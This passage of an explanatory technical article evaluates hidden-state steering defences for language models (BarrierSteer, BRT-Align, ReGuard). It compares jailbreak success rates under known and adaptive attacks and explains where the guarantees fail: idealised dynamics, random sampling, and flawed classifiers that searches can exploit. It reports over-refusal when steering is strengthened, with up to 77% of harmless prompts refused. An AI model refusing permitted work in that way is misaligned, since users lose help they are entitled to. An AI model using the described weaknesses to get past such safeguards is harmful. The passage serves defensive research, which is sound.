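| Model | Known, undefended | Known, SaP | Known, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
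| Gemma 2, 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral, 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 2 points, which supports Tran and colleagues' claim that the method preserves the models' usefulness. But on a test of school mathematics, Qwen2's score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

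Raising α strengthens the correction, because a larger α requires a faster return from outside the safe set. On Qwen2, setting α = 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its general knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 risk categories. On Qwen2, a single barrier reduced the share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

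### Whether the assumed dynamics hold

BarrierSteer assumes that the hidden state h obeys dh/dt = u with no limit on u. This is the point robot's model with thousands of dimensions. Since u = 0 keeps any set invariant in that model, the theorem places almost no requirements on the learned boundary, the same weakness that Kim found in demonstrations on robots that can stop instantly. A language model's hidden state cannot be held still, because each new token starts a new computation. Tran and colleagues defend the assumption as a local approximation that the method renews at every token.

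BRT-Align uses the language model's real transitions, but its state is incomplete. It contains only one layer's vector for the latest token, while the next token also depends on stored vectors for all earlier tokens. Two texts with the same hidden state in layer 20 can therefore continue differently, like the two carts in the photograph. Karnik and Bansal leave out the earlier vectors because the full state grows with the text. ReGuard's state includes much more of the history, and its training uses simulated outcomes instead of assumed dynamics. This requires a reliable simulator, which the ReGuard paper calls an open challenge for many tasks.

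BRT-Align also assumes that the model always outputs the most likely token. Many applications sample tokens at random, and ordinary sampling gives every token a positive probability. Steering hidden states therefore cannot guarantee that the model never produces harmful text. A 0.1% chance of a harmful continuation at each token becomes a 39% chance over 500 tokens.

### What "invariant" means behind a learned boundary

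If the dynamics were exact and every correction worked, the hidden state would stay where the learned function is nonnegative. Harmful text that the classifier misses lies inside this region, so invariance gives no protection against it. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee covers learned constraints on hidden states and not the text itself. Later layers can still turn an apparently safe hidden state into harmful text.

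Searching for a high score can also make rare classifier errors common. Suppose one in 1,000 possible corrections leads to harmful text that the classifier wrongly rates as the safest of all. A search that tries 1,000 random corrections and keeps the highest-rated one would select a harmful correction about 63% of the time.

The evaluations of BRT-Align and BarrierSteer would not reveal such errors, because in each case the same classifier labeled the training data and scored the results. An attack success rate of zero means that the classifier labeled no response as harmful. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, the steered model outputs a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but makes little sense as a continuation.

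The labels also introduce errors. If a response turns harmful at its hundredth token, BarrierSteer also labels the 99 harmless tokens before it as unsafe in its training data. The same opening can occur in a harmless response, where it is labeled safe. The classifier can then learn only how often responses with that opening turned harmful in the training data. That frequency is useful for early warning, but it describes the unsteered model and may change once steering begins.

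### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned boundary can carry over to similar inputs. BRT-Align, when trained on one collection of prompts, detected offensive responses about as well on two others. BarrierSteer's results on known attacks show that it can handle new harmful requests when the attack style is familiar.

The adaptive attack is a harder test because it searches for prompts that the defence handles badly. Against Gemma 2 it still succeeded 53% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs. A simpler method that removes one fixed direction from the hidden state reduced this to 32%, but the model then refused more harmless prompts and its mathematics score fell from 74% to 50%. Tran and colleagues warn that near-zero success rates on known attacks do not show absolute robustness. They expect new kinds of harm to require new labelled data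 and barriers.

ReGuard has a related limit when the specification changes, because Pandya and colleagues trained each guardrail for one fixed margin function. A user who defines an unacceptable outcome differently would need a new guardrail. Moving the cart's wall changes one number in the formula, but changing a learned specification requires collecting examples of the new failure, training again and repeating the tests.
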